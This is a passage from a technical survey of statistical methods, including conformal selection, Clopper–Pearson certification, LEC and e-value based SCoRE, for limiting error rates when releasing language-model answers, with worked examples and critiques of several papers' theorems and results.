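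The result follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test at a given error level. That test ranks cases by their *likelihood ratio*, which here measures how much more common a set of signals is among correct answers than among wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an answer is correct equal this ratio multiplied by the overall odds of a correct answer. The overall odds are the same for every answer, so ranking by likelihood ratio gives the same order as ranking by *q*. So a predictor trained on too many wrong answers can still rank answers perfectly, even though its probabilities will be too low.

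Since only the order of the scores matters, overconfidence reduces power only when it varies between answers, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that it varies by type of question. If a model states 90% confidence on both spatial puzzles and arithmetic but is right far less often on the puzzles, its puzzle answers still rank as high as its arithmetic answers.

A well-calibrated score can still rank answers poorly. If every answer's score is the model's overall accuracy, the scores are perfectly calibrated but do not rank the answers at all. The best possible ranking also depends on which signals the score uses. For example, combining a model's self-rating with the agreement between its repeated answers can separate answers that have the same self-rating.

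### Too few calibration answers

No p-value can be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1). If the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) releases *k* answers, each of their p-values is at most α*k*/*m*. Therefore 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α*k*/*m*, or

*k* ≥ *m* / (α(*n* + 1)).

BH releases either no answers or at least this many. The table shows this minimum for a batch of 500 and a 5% target.

| Calibration answers | Smallest possible release | Share of the batch |
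|---|---|---|
| 30 | 323 | 65% |
| 100 | 100 | 20% |
| 500 | 20 | 4% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 1% |

With 100 calibration answers, the smallest possible release is 100 new answers, all of which must score higher than every wrong calibration answer. If one wrong calibration answer scores above the cut-off, the minimum rises to 199, so a single error can reduce a release of 150 answers to none.

The limit is most severe for a model that is rarely right. If only 50 of the 500 new answers are correct, even a score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one will almost always release nothing with 100 calibration answers, because 50 is below the minimum share of the batch that can be released. That minimum is 1/(α(*n* + 1)) for any batch size *m*, so changing the batch size doesn't help. The operator has to label more answers or accept a higher target. With fewer than 19 calibration answers, nothing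 can be released at a 5% target.

Random tie-breaking relaxes the limit because it can produce a p-value below 1/(*n* + 1). Very small releases then become possible, but whether they occur depends partly on chance.

### Why the same labels cannot simply do both jobs

An operator who trains the score has to split the labels between training and calibration. More training data improves the ranking, and more calibration data lowers the smallest possible release. *Optimized Conformal Selection* (Bai and Jin, 2024) simulated splits that used 25%, 50% or 75% of the labels for training, and the best choice varied by setting.

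What Bai and Jin call the greedy approach avoids the split by trying several scores on the calibration set and keeping the one that releases the most answers, but this breaks the guarantee. A score can be chosen because the wrong calibration answers happen to score low on it, and wrong answers in the new batch will not generally score as low. The calibration answers and the new ones are then no longer exchangeable.

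In the earlier example of a useless score and a model that is wrong half the time, the method releases any answers in only about one batch in ten at a 5% target. If the operator has 20 such random scores, at least one releases answers in 88% of batches. Half of the released answers are wrong, so the greedy approach has an FDR of about 44%. It also exceeded the target by a wide margin in Bai and Jin's experiments, which used real prediction models.

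### Optimized Conformal Selection

Bai and Jin's method, OptCS, lets the operator choose or train the score on the calibration data, provided that the procedure treats the new answer and the calibration answers alike. The earlier proof for exchangeable data, which pooled one new answer with the calibration set, relies on the same symmetry.

OptCS chooses among existing scores separately for each new answer *j*. It adds *j* to the calibration set as if it were a wrong answer, sets the p-value of *j* to 0, and runs BH once with each score. It then picks the score that releases the most answers and uses it to compute the real p-value of *j*. If *j* is wrong, the choice depends only on which answers are in this enlarged set, not on which of them is new, so the p-value is still valid. This symmetry fails if *j* is correct, but releasing a correct answer is not an error.

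Let *Rⱼ* be the number of answers released in the winning trial run for answer *j*. Answer *j* passes if its p-value is at most α*Rⱼ*/*m*. Because *Rⱼ* can differ between answers, a last step has to remove some of those that pass. For example, if a wrong answer passes with *Rⱼ* = 100 but the final release contains only 80 answers, it adds 1/80 to the false discovery proportion instead of the 1/100 that the proof allows. OptCS keeps such an answer with a probability of 80%, which brings its average contribution back to 1/100. For these random decisions, Bai and Jin recommend drawing one random number for the whole batch, which gave them higher power and steadier results than drawing one per answer. They prove that in large samples, if one score is clearly the best, OptCS releases about as many correct answers as that score would.

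A second version trains the score on all the labels. It adds the new answers to the training data, labels them all as wrong, and scores each answer with a predictor trained on all the others. If a new answer is in fact wrong, its assumed label is accurate, so training treats it exactly like a wrong calibration answer.

In large samples, labelling correct answers as wrong does not change the ranking. The new answers resemble the labelled ones, so the extra "wrong" labels multiply every answer's estimated probability of being correct by the same factor, *n*/(*n* + *m*). With *n* = 400 labelled answers and *m* = 100 new ones, the factor is 0.8. In smaller samples, the false labels weaken the signal, especially when the new batch is large compared with the labelled set. For that case, Bai and Jin offer a slower variant that trains with only one new answer at a time.

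The standard version needs *n* + *m* training runs, or 500 in this example. This is practical because the operator retrains only the small predictor, not the language model. With 200 calibration answers and 500 new ones, training took between half a minute and a few minutes on ordinary processors.

Bai and Jin tested this version on generated chest X-ray reports, using 400 labelled reports and 100 new ones in each of 500 runs. The ordinary method trained its predictor on 250 reports and calibrated on the other 150. Using all 400 for both purposes increased power with each of three types of predictor. Part of this increase probably came from lowering the resolution limit. At a 5% target, the smallest possible release is 14 reports with 150 calibration reports and 5 with 400.

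### Adaptive Conformal Selection

Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ACS*, take a different approach, which reveals the labels gradually. Adaptive Conformal Selection (ACS) starts by setting aside some labelled answers to train a first predictor. It mixes the other *n* labelled answers with the *m* new ones and repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the FDR of releasing every new answer still in the pool, as *m*/(*n* + 1) × (1 + wrong labelled answers left) / (new answers left).
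2. If the estimate is at most α, release those new answers and stop.
3. Otherwise, remove the least promising answer from the pool, reveal whether it was labelled or new, and update the ranking of the rest.

With a fixed ranking, ACS is ordinary conformal selection, because it uses the same estimate as BH. The resolution limit therefore applies to ACS too. ACS also lets the analyst (in practice, usually a program) change the ranking along the way, as long as the changes use only permitted information.

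| Answers | What the analyst may use |
|---|---|
| Labelled and correct | Everything, from the start |
| Labelled and already removed | Everything |
| New and already removed | The signals, and the label if a human has since checked the answer |
| Wrong labelled answers and new answers still in the pool | The signals of each answer and the size of each group, but not which group an answer belongs to |

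The analyst can use this information to retrain the predictor or switch to another type. The people who check withheld answers can supply new labels, so checking the first answers removed can improve the ranking of those still in the pool.

The FDR guarantee still holds because the analyst can't tell a wrong labelled answer from a wrong new one. Let *N* and *V* be the numbers of wrong labelled answers and wrong new answers left in the pool. Suppose *N* = 4 and *V* = 5, so the ratio *V*/(1 + *N*) is 1. If the analyst removes a wrong answer, it is labelled with probability 4/9, which raises the ratio to 5/4, and new with probability 5/9, which lowers it to 4/5. The average is still 1. Removing a correct answer doesn't change the ratio.

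This holds at every step, except that once *N* reaches 0 the ratio can only fall. The ratio is therefore a *supermartingale*, a process that never rises on average. By the optional stopping theorem, no rule for when to stop can raise its average above the starting value, which is at most *m*/(*n* + 1) because the wrong answers are divided at random between the labelled and new groups. When ACS stops, the false discovery proportion equals the estimated FDR × (*n* + 1)/*m* × *V*/(1 + *N*). The estimate is at most α and the product of the other two factors averages at most 1, so the FDR is at most α.

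The language-model experiment used the same two models, question sets and chest X-ray reports as *Conformal Alignment*. Each run had 1,000 new prompts and 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled ones, of which 10% trained the first predictor and 20% tuned the signals. On average over 200 runs, ACS and ordinary conformal selection both kept the FDR within the target, but ACS had substantially higher power, particularly at strict targets. Using labels for the removed answers and retraining after every 20 removals increased power further. The gains were largest with 100 labelled prompts and a predictor that needs a lot of data.

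The split probably exaggerates the advantage of ACS. With 100 labelled prompts, the ordinary method trained its predictor on only ten examples, whereas Gui and colleagues recommended using 30% to 50% of the labels for training in *Conformal Alignment*. Bai and Jin's comparison on X-ray reports is fairer in this respect, because the ordinary method could train on more than half of the labels. In their simulations, training on all the labels with OptCS gave higher power than ACS.

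ACS can serve aims other than power, such as variety among the selected cases. A fixed score tends to select similar cases, which is a drawback for a laboratory that wants drug candidates with different mechanisms. Because the analyst is allowed to see the signals of every answer in the pool, ACS can move a case up the ranking when few others like it remain. In simulations, this made the correctly selected cases more varied. Power was lower than when ACS aimed at power alone, but still higher than with ordinary conformal selection. ACS needs the whole batch at the start, so it does not suit a service that must decide on each answer as it arrives.

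## Methods that limit selective risk directly, and how they compare

Conformal selection cannot set its cut-off until a whole batch of answers has arrived, because the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) uses all the new p-values. A chatbot has to decide about each answer as it comes, and for a batch of one the false discovery rate (FDR) is just the joint error, the probability that the answer is both released and wrong. The alternative is to choose a score cut-off once, from the calibration set alone, and release every later answer that scores above it. The operator then wants to limit the selective risk, which is the probability that an answer is wrong given that it was released. Several papers on such methods call this quantity the FDR, although their formulas condition on release.

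### Certifying one cut-off

Suppose an operator fixes a cut-off before seeing any labels. In the calibration set, 124 answers score above it and two of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 1.6%, but the true rate could be higher. If it were 5%, two or fewer errors among 124 independent answers would occur just under 5% of the time. The operator can therefore state with 95% confidence that the selective risk is at most 5%.

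This is the *Clopper–Pearson bound*. With *k* errors among *r* calibration answers above the cut-off, the upper bound *b* is the error rate at which

P(Binomial(*r*, *b*) ≤ *k*) = δ,

where δ is the chance of failure that the operator accepts, here 0.05. If there are no errors, *b* = 1 − δ^(1/*r*), so 59 correct answers are enough to certify a 5% limit and 58 are not. A quicker alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2*r*)) to the observed error rate. In the example it gives a bound of 12.6%, much looser than the exact one.

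Conformal selection limits the false discovery rate on average over calibration sets. The Clopper–Pearson bound holds for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets, and if it holds for the operator's set, it applies to all answers the cut-off releases later. It requires independent data from a distribution that does not change, which is a stronger assumption than the exchangeability needed for conformal selection.

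### Searching for a cut-off

The operator wants the lowest cut-off that passes, but each cut-off tried is another chance to pass by luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) therefore limits the number of attempts. Its algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), sorts the calibration cases by confidence and runs a binary search. It tests the middle case's score as a cut-off, then repeats the test on the lower-scoring half if the bound is below the target, or on the higher-scoring half if it is not.

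With 1,000 calibration cases, the search takes ten steps. SGR tests each at δ/10, so that the chances of failure add up to at most δ. With a 5% risk target and δ = 0.05, a test then needs at least 104 error-free answers to pass, compared with 59 at the full δ.

The theorem limits the probability that the selective risk exceeds the computed bound at any step, but it does not guarantee that the final bound meets the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that the bound can be far from the target when the confidence score is poor, and the algorithm still returns a cut-off. An operator therefore has to compare the returned bound with the target and withhold all answers if the bound is higher. The proof also treats each cut-off as fixed, although the search chooses it using earlier results. For a rigorous guarantee, an operator could list the candidate cut-offs in advance and divide δ among all of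 them.

SGR worked well on image classifiers in its original tests. In one test, it was given a CIFAR-10 network with 93.5% accuracy and a 1% error target to meet with 99.9% confidence. Using about 5,000 calibration images, SGR accepted 78.6% of the test images, and the network misclassified 0.92% of those.

*COIN* applies the same idea to language models, but starts with the strictest cut-off and lowers it for as long as the upper bound stays within α. According to its theorem, the selective risk at the final cut-off is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. *COIN* does not correct for the number of cut-offs, on the grounds that error rates usually rise as the cut-off falls.

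The order of the search is enough to keep the chance of ending at a cut-off with too high a selective risk to at most δ. To end at such a cut-off, the scan must first pass the earliest one on its way down, and the chance of that is at most δ. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this argument for a scan over a fixed grid that stops at the first failure. The argument does not require error rates to rise steadily.

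The scan needs a sensible starting point. Taken literally, the rule in *COIN* would never release anything, because one correct calibration answer gives an upper bound of 95% on the error rate. Kotte starts at the first cut-off with at least 20 calibration answers above it, which is still very few. With Kotte's Hoeffding bound and δ = 0.1, the first cut-off can meet a 10% target only if at least 150 answers lie above it. Kotte tested six open-weight models on eight datasets at targets from 5% to 20%. The Hoeffding version certified a cut-off in 51 of 716 configurations, and a sequential test based on betting certified 80. Starting with so few answers may partly explain why so few configurations passed. The models were also often wrong, with average error rates above 30% on all but one dataset.

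Certificates have their own version of the empty-batch problem, because δ limits false certificates as a share of all calibration sets, including those for which the method certifies nothing. If a model is wrong 20% of the time and its score is unrelated to correctness, a valid method with δ = 5% will certify a 10% risk limit for at most 5% of calibration sets, but every certificate it issues will be false.

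### Correctness by entailment

Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, replace exact matching with a rule that counts an answer as correct if it *entails* the reference, meaning that the reference must be true if the answer is. Exact matching rejects valid answers that are worded differently from the reference, which can make a method withhold almost everything. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that a released answer fails the entailment test, and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets. They call this failure probability FDR-E, but it is a selective risk.

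The simpler of their two algorithms is SGR with human entailment labels. Because these labels are expensive, the other algorithm also uses unlabelled examples. It learns from the labelled examples which answers to treat as entailing a reference, applies this rule to the unlabelled ones, and includes a limit on the resulting labelling errors in the final bound. It can also combine several confidence signals, each with its own threshold. If no threshold reaches the target, the method searches for the lowest limit it can certify, so the operator again has to check the returned value.

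### Limiting the average

An upper confidence bound leaves a margin for bad luck, which costs power. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, try to avoid this by limiting the selective risk on average over calibration sets. LEC, short for linear expectation constraints, picks the lowest cut-off at which

1 + wrong calibration answers released ≤ α × calibration answers released.

At a 5% target, 20 error-free answers are enough. LEC's rule closely resembles BH, which compares the same numerator with the number of new answers above the cut-off. LEC instead uses the number of calibration answers above the cut-off, so it does not need a batch of new answers.

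The theorem wrongly states that, under exchangeability, a released answer has at most probability α of being wrong for any size of calibration set. Suppose again that a model is wrong 20% of the time and that its score is unrelated to correctness. With a 10% target, LEC releases answers whenever the ten highest-scoring calibration answers are all correct, which happens for 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, of calibration sets. New answers above the cut-off are no more likely to be correct than any others, so the selective risk is 20%, twice the stated limit, even though the data meet every assumption of the theorem.

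The error is in a step that treats the new answer as interchangeable with the calibration answers after the rule has set the cut-off. Only the calibration answers influence the cut-off, and the rule picks one at which they happen to contain few errors. The step is modelled on a proof from *conformal risk control*, a method for limiting average losses, but that proof requires a loss that can only fall as the rule becomes stricter. LEC's loss falls when the rule withholds a wrong answer but rises when it withholds a correct one.

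LEC seems to stay close to its target when the score is informative and the calibration set is large. At a 5% target on the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA, its average error with OpenChat-3.5 was 4.97% over 500 random splits. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-14B, LEC released 71.9% of the correct answers, compared with 62.4% for a Clopper–Pearson cut-off. Some of that difference arises because the Clopper–Pearson cut-off is designed to give a stronger guarantee, a limit that holds for most calibration sets.

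Wang and colleagues also use LEC to pass questions from one model to another. If the first model's answer scores too low, a second model answers the question, and if that answer also scores too low, the system withholds both. The operator has to calibrate the two cut-offs together, because the first cut-off determines which questions reach the second model. On CommonsenseQA at a 5% target, Qwen2.5-3B alone answered 20.3% of the questions, and adding LLaMA-3.1-8B raised this to 33.9%. LLaMA-3.1-8B could answer 33.4% on its own, so the main benefit was that the smaller model produced half of the released answers.

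*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (August 2026) identifies the problem with LEC's loss and states a weaker theorem. As the calibration set grows without limit, the selective risk falls to α or below, provided the release rate does not shrink to zero. This condition excludes cases like the useless score. The theorem gives no guarantee for any finite calibration set.

The A-CRC-QA method requires a condition much like LEC's to hold at the chosen cut-off and at every stricter one. As printed, this requirement is almost impossible to meet. At a 15% target, the highest-scoring calibration answer contributes at most 0.15 towards a required margin of about 0.85, so the condition fails at the strictest cut-off unless at least six answers tie for the top score. The experiments must have used a different rule wherever the scores had few ties.

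Their results are also hard to trust, because two nearly identical rules differ more than they should. On the reading-comprehension test CoQA, LEC exceeded the 15% target in 25.5% of the random splits, A-CRC-QA in 12.5% and the Clopper–Pearson method in 2.5%, which is a plausible order. But a version of A-CRC-QA without the requirement for stricter cut-offs exceeded the target in 65% of splits, even though it is almost the same rule as LEC.

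The table lists what each theorem limits.

| Method | Quantity and limit | Sense in which the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| SGR | Selective risk, at most the returned bound | With probability 1 − δ over calibration sets |
| COIN | Selective risk, at most α | With probability 1 − δ over calibration sets |
| Selective Generation | Probability that a released answer does not entail the reference, at most α or the returned bound | With probability 1 − δ over calibration sets |
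| LEC | Selective risk, at most α | On average over calibration sets, but the theorem is false as stated |
| A-CRC-QA | Selective risk, at most α | Only as the calibration set grows without limit |
| Conformal selection | FDR, at most α | On average over calibration sets and batches |

### Comparisons with conformal selection

Two studies compare the approaches directly and reach opposite conclusions. *COIN* reports much higher power than Gui and colleagues' Conformal Alignment, with 0.85 against 0.49 on CommonsenseQA using Qwen2.5-14B and a 15% target. But the comparison counts power as zero in any trial where the test error exceeds the target. Conformal Alignment keeps its average error close to the target, so its error may well exceed the target in about half of the trials, and each of those would count as zero power.

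The same scoring rule explains why, in that study, the Hoeffding version of COIN had higher power (0.92) than the Clopper–Pearson version (0.79) with Vicuna-13B and a 25% target. The Hoeffding bound is looser, so it cannot release more answers from the same calibration data. Its power can be higher only because it exceeded the target less often.

Huang and colleagues found the reverse when they compared Conformal Labeling with SGR over 1,000 random splits, using the same models and scores for both. For multiple-choice questions, they labelled a random 10% of each dataset for calibration and used the rest for testing. The results below are for the medical questions of MedMCQA, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and a 10% target.

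| Method | Questions labelled | FDR | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Labeling | 54.83% | 9.86% | 69.37% |
| SGR | 33.67% | 6.43% | 44.34% |
| Model labels everything | 100% | 28.90% | 100% |

Per 1,000 questions, Conformal Labeling kept about 210 more labels than SGR, and roughly 15% of the extra labels were wrong. Kotte shows that a model with error rate μ must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its answers to bring the selective risk down to α, even with a score that ranks every wrong answer last. That minimum is 21% here, so neither method could have labelled everything.

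SGR aims to keep the risk within 10% for most calibration sets, so its average risk has to be below 10%. How much of the gap this explains depends on the confidence level. Huang and colleagues list a setting of ε = 0.2 for SGR without defining ε. Their appendix calls the permitted chance of failure δ, so ε is presumably the same quantity, which would make the confidence level 80%. That level is not very demanding, and dividing δ among the search steps probably accounts for part of the gap.

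The stronger guarantee sacrifices a smaller share of labels as the calibration set grows. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of images, Conformal Labeling kept 65.0% of one network's labels and SGR kept 62.2%. On MedMCQA with Qwen3-32B, however, Conformal Labeling kept 37.1% and SGR kept 2.1%, probably because SGR's search found no acceptable cut-off in most of those runs.

### Why SGR appears to miss its target

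In some tests with generated solutions, SGR's reported FDR is far above the target. On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, the FDR ranges from 43% to 51% at a 5% target. These figures do not show that SGR's theorem fails, because the theorem concerns the selective risk rather than the FDR.

The table of results is enough to estimate that risk. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SGR released 7.71% of all answers and 9.06% of the correct ones. Since 79.83% of the model's answers were correct, correct releases made up about 7.23% of all answers and wrong releases about 0.48%. Only about 6% of the released answers were therefore wrong, although the reported FDR is 43.17%. Most released answers must have come from a few runs that released many fairly accurate answers, while many other runs released a handful that were mostly wrong. This could happen if the experiment used the cut-off that SGR returns even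 when its bound exceeded the target.

It is also unclear how the reported averages treat empty runs, in which no answers are released. On the Zebra-Logic puzzles with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, SGR released on average 0.03% of 450 test answers, or at most 0.16 answers per run after allowing for rounding. At least 84% of the runs therefore released nothing. If those runs counted as zero, as the FDR formula requires, the average FDR could not exceed 16%, but the table gives 69.33%. The average must have excluded the empty runs or counted them differently, so these rows are not a fair test of SGR.

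### The gap between 94% and 0.09%

Huang and colleagues also compare Conformal Labeling with a baseline they call BH. On MATH-L5, a set of 721 hard mathematics problems, Conformal Labeling had a power of 94.25% with Qwen3-4B-Instruct at a 10% target, and the baseline had 0.09%. The baseline applies the BH procedure to *p*₀, the p-value based only on the wrong calibration answers, without correcting the level. Its low power is therefore not evidence against ordinary conformal selection, which makes the same selections as Conformal Labeling.

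Of the 300 calibration answers, about 27 were wrong in a typical run. Apart from random tie-breaking, the smallest possible *p*₀ was then 1/28. With 421 new answers and a 10% target, BH can accept that value only if at least 151 new answers outscore every wrong calibration answer. This almost never happened, so the baseline released almost no answers.

Conformal Labeling's correction raises the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) level from 0.10 to 0.1 × 301/28 = 1.075, so the method releases the whole batch. This met the 10% target because the model's error rate was 8.88%. The result therefore reflects the size of the correction and is weak evidence of how well either procedure selects.

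Two older corrections, Storey-BH and Quantile-BH, estimate the error rate from the p-values instead of the calibration labels. On this test, Storey-BH had a power of 61.42% and Quantile-BH 29.00%. If the operator already has calibration labels, they are a better source for the estimate.

### An FDR within target when most released answers are wrong

A method can also meet its FDR limit while labelling almost no answers. On Zebra-Logic, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 31.40% of the puzzles wrong. At a 5% target, Conformal Labeling had an FDR of 4.78%, but its power was 0.01% and it labelled only 0.02% of the puzzles.

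Allowing for rounding, a labelled share of 0.02% of 450 puzzles means the method released between 68 and 113 answers across all 1,000 runs. A power of 0.01% means between 15 and 46 of these were correct. From these two figures alone, between 31% and 86% of the released answers were wrong.

The FDR, the average false discovery proportion over 1,000 runs, was 4.78%, so the proportions add up to about 48. A run's proportion is never larger than the number of wrong answers released in it. The method therefore released at least 48 wrong answers and at most about 46 correct ones, which means at least half of the answers it released were wrong. The FDR still met the target because the method released nothing in about nine runs in ten, and those runs counted as zero.

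Huang and colleagues prefer the FDR to the selective risk, citing the objections by Benjamini and Hochberg and by Storey. For this model and score, the selective risk would have been more useful, because an operator could have seen from it that the few released labels were worse than the model's answers in general.

### Choosing a guarantee

The FDR suits batch screening if someone uses each batch as a unit and the method releases many answers from it, for example when a research group needs 5,000 labels for a dataset. BH can adapt its cut-off to the batch, and it needs no extra margin for a confidence bound. An operator who reports the FDR should also report how often the method releases nothing.

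Huang and colleagues tested whether such labels improve classifiers. They trained classifiers on 2,000 labelled examples from an artificial dataset, then added the labels that Conformal Labeling had selected at a 10% target. Accuracy rose from 64.9% to 69.6% for a nearest-neighbour classifier but only from 59.8% to 60.1% for XGBoost. Calibration used another 2,000 true labels, which were left out of the training data in both cases. Adding those instead might have helped as much, so the gain over training on all the true labels is unknown.

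For live answers, a fixed cut-off with a high-probability limit on the selective risk is usually the better choice. A chatbot operator may calibrate once and use the cut-off for months, so a limit that holds only on average over many calibration sets gives little protection if that one set happens to be unrepresentative. A COIN-style scan with a starting point fixed in advance can provide a high-probability limit if there are enough labels. At a 5% target and 95% confidence, the operator needs 59 calibration answers above the cut-off if all are correct, and 181 if four are wrong. If the operator cannot get that many labels, LEC's rule may still give a reasonable cut-off, but the operator should treat it as an estimate and check the error rate on fresh answers.

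Each recalibration also adds another chance of failure. With twelve independent monthly certificates at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is false can reach 46%. Using δ = 0.05/12 each month keeps the yearly chance of a false certificate within 5%, but raises the minimum number of error-free answers from 59 to 107.

A limit on selective risk applies to the average over all released answers, and those just above the cut-off are usually less reliable than the rest. If every answer has to be at least 95% likely to be correct, the operator needs a well-calibrated score and a stricter cut-off. In an ImageNet test by Huang and colleagues, accepting only labels whose calibrated probability was above 95% gave an error rate of 2.8% and a power of 57%. Conformal Labeling with a 5% target also accepted less certain labels, and reached an FDR of 5.0% and a power of 72%.

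## Errors that differ in severity

The limits described so far count every wrong answer as one error, so a radiology report that misses a tumour can count the same towards the false discovery rate (FDR) as one that leaves out a minor finding. In examples from *ReEvalMed* (2025), a benchmark for automatic graders of medical reports, giving a tumour's size as 4 cm instead of 8 cm can lead to entirely different treatment, while calling a severely enlarged heart "moderate-to-severe" counts as insignificant.

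An operator can express these differences with a *loss* *L*, a number from 0 for a harmless answer to 1 for the worst possible one. In March 2026, Bai and Jin published a method for limiting such losses, called SCoRE (Selective Conformal Risk control with E-values). It can limit either of two quantities:

- The *marginal deployment risk* is the expected loss from release, E[*L* × *ψ*], where *ψ* is 1 if the method releases the answer and 0 if it withholds it.
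- The *selective deployment risk* is the expected average loss per released answer, E[(sum of the released answers' losses) / max(*R*, 1)].

Suppose the method releases three answers from a batch of ten, with losses of 0, 0.1 and 0.5. The total loss is 0.6, which averages 0.06 per answer in the batch and 0.2 per released answer. If every loss is 0 or 1, the first average is the joint error and the second is the FDR.

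Like a limit on the joint error, a limit on the expected loss from release suits an operator with a fixed budget, such as a laboratory that can afford to waste only a certain amount of money on failed drug candidates. A limit on the average loss suits an operator who wants the released answers to be good, however many there are.

### Why p-values fit poorly

With a yes-or-no loss, the expected loss from release is the probability that an answer is both wrong and released, and a conformal p-value can limit that probability directly. This does not work for a graded loss, because the expected loss is then not the probability of a single event.

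The operator could create one by choosing a threshold *c* and calling an answer wrong if its loss exceeds *c*. With *c* = 0, the slightest discrepancy makes a report wrong, so the method withholds many reports that are nearly perfect. With *c* = 0.2, losses up to 0.2 count for nothing, and the released reports could have an average loss of almost 0.2 without a single "wrong" one among them. The expected loss depends on every threshold at once:

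E[*L* × *ψ*] = ∫₀¹ P(*L* > *c* and the answer is released) d*c*.

A p-value for one threshold bounds the probability inside the integral at only one value of *c*. Bai and Jin therefore use e-values, which are defined in terms of an expectation.

### What an e-value is

Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. They interpret it as a bet in which a sceptic of the null hypothesis pays one dollar and receives *E* dollars once the data are in, where *E* is the e-value. If the null hypothesis is true, the sceptic makes no profit on average, so a large payout is evidence against it.

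Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and a sceptic suspects that it favours heads. Each head multiplies the sceptic's money by 1.6 and each tail by 0.4. For a fair coin the average factor is 1, so the bet is fair. The sceptic reinvests everything after each toss, as in the betting game in *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026). Seven heads in eight tosses turn one dollar into 1.6⁷ × 0.4 ≈ 10.7 dollars, so the e-value is about 10.7.

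By Markov's inequality, the chance that *E* reaches 1/α is at most α if the null hypothesis is true. If *E* were 20 or more in over 5% of cases, its average would exceed 1. The sceptic can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if *E* is at least 20. The coin's e-value of 10.7 is too low for that, although the usual p-value for the same tosses, 0.035, is low enough to reject at the same level.

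Markov's inequality loses power here because it uses only the average of *E*. An *all-or-nothing* e-value avoids this loss. It equals 1/α if a p-value is at most α and 0 otherwise, so it rejects in exactly the same cases as the p-value.

### Two short proofs

For graded losses, Bai and Jin require that *E* ≥ 0 and

E[*L* × *E*] ≤ 1.

Such an *E* is called a risk-adjusted e-value. An ordinary e-value is the special case in which *L* is 1 if the null hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Under the condition, *E* can frequently take large values only if the loss is usually small in those cases, so a large *E* is evidence that the answer is fairly harmless.

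To limit the expected loss from release, the operator releases an answer if *E* ≥ 1/α. A released answer then has α*E* ≥ 1, so its loss *L* is at most α*LE*. A withheld answer causes no loss, and 0 is also at most α*LE*. Taking averages gives

E[*L* × *ψ*] ≤ α E[*L* × *E*] ≤ α.

To limit the average loss per released answer, the operator uses e-BH, the e-value form of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), which Wang and Ramdas (2020) introduced in *False discovery rate control with e-values*. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th e-value is at least *m*/(α*k*), and selects the *k* answers with the largest e-values. This is the same as applying BH to the reciprocals of the e-values. With four answers (*m* = 4) and a 10% target (α = 0.1), the thresholds for *k* = 1 to 4 are 40, 20, 13.3 and 10. If the e-values are 25, 22, 14 and 3, e-BH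 releases the first three answers.

Suppose e-BH releases *R* answers. Each has *E* ≥ *m*/(α*R*), so 1/*R* ≤ α*E*/*m*. A released answer adds *L*/*R*, which is at most α*LE*/*m*, to the batch's average loss. A withheld answer adds nothing. Each of the *m* answers therefore contributes at most α/*m* on average, and together they contribute at most α.

This proof, unlike those for ordinary BH, works under any form of dependence because the inequality holds within every batch before any averaging. Wang and Ramdas established this for ordinary e-values, and *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a similarly short proof. But Wang and Ramdas warn that e-BH will typically be no more powerful than BH if the only e-values available are converted p-values.

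### Building the e-value from past losses

SCoRE ranks answers by a score that is low for safe answers, typically a predicted loss. It works like a confidence score turned upside down. Suppose for the moment that the operator knows the new answer's true loss as well as the losses of the *n* calibration answers. The operator pools all *n* + 1 answers and picks a cut-off on the predicted loss without using the information about which answer is new. Let *S* be the total loss of the pooled answers that pass the cut-off. Then

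*E* = (*n* + 1)/*S* if the new answer passes, and *E* = 0 if it does not.

If the new answer passes, *L* × *E* is *n* + 1 times the new answer's share of the total loss *S*. Because the answers are exchangeable, each one is equally likely to be the new one, so that share averages 1/(*n* + 1). *L* × *E* therefore averages at most 1, however poor the predictions are.

To limit the expected loss from releasing an answer, SCoRE uses the loosest cut-off at which *S*/(*n* + 1) is at most α. Any new answer that passes this cut-off has *E* ≥ 1/α.

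The operator doesn't know the new loss, so SCoRE computes *E* for every possible loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and keeps the smallest *E*. The true loss is one of these values, so the smallest *E* cannot exceed the *E* for the true loss. E[*L* × *E*] therefore stays at or below 1.

For this limit, the whole search reduces to a simple rule, which is to release the answer if

(1 + total loss of the calibration answers that look at least as safe) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

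When errors differ in severity, the conformal p-value formula can add up losses instead of counting errors. Suppose there are 99 calibration answers, and eight of those that look at least as safe as the new one have a loss of 0.2 each, while the others have none. The result is (1 + 1.6)/100 = 0.026, which is within a 5% limit, so the method releases the answer. If any loss above zero counted as an error, the p-value would be (1 + 8)/100 = 0.09 and the method would withhold the answer. Bai and Jin show that the rule is equivalent to conformal risk control, applied to a loss that counts only if the method releases the answer.

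The added 1 is the largest possible loss, which can use up much of the allowed error if typical losses are far smaller. Suppose a report can contain up to 14 errors and the operator wants at most half an error per report on average. With 99 calibration reports, the added term is 14/100 = 0.14 errors, more than a quarter of the allowance. Capping the loss shrinks this term, but the guarantee then covers only the capped loss. In some simulations, Bai and Jin capped squared prediction errors at roughly their 95th percentile.

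To limit the average loss per released answer, SCoRE uses the loosest cut-off at which

*m*/(*n* + 1) × (ℓ + calibration losses that pass) / (1 + other new answers that pass) ≤ α.

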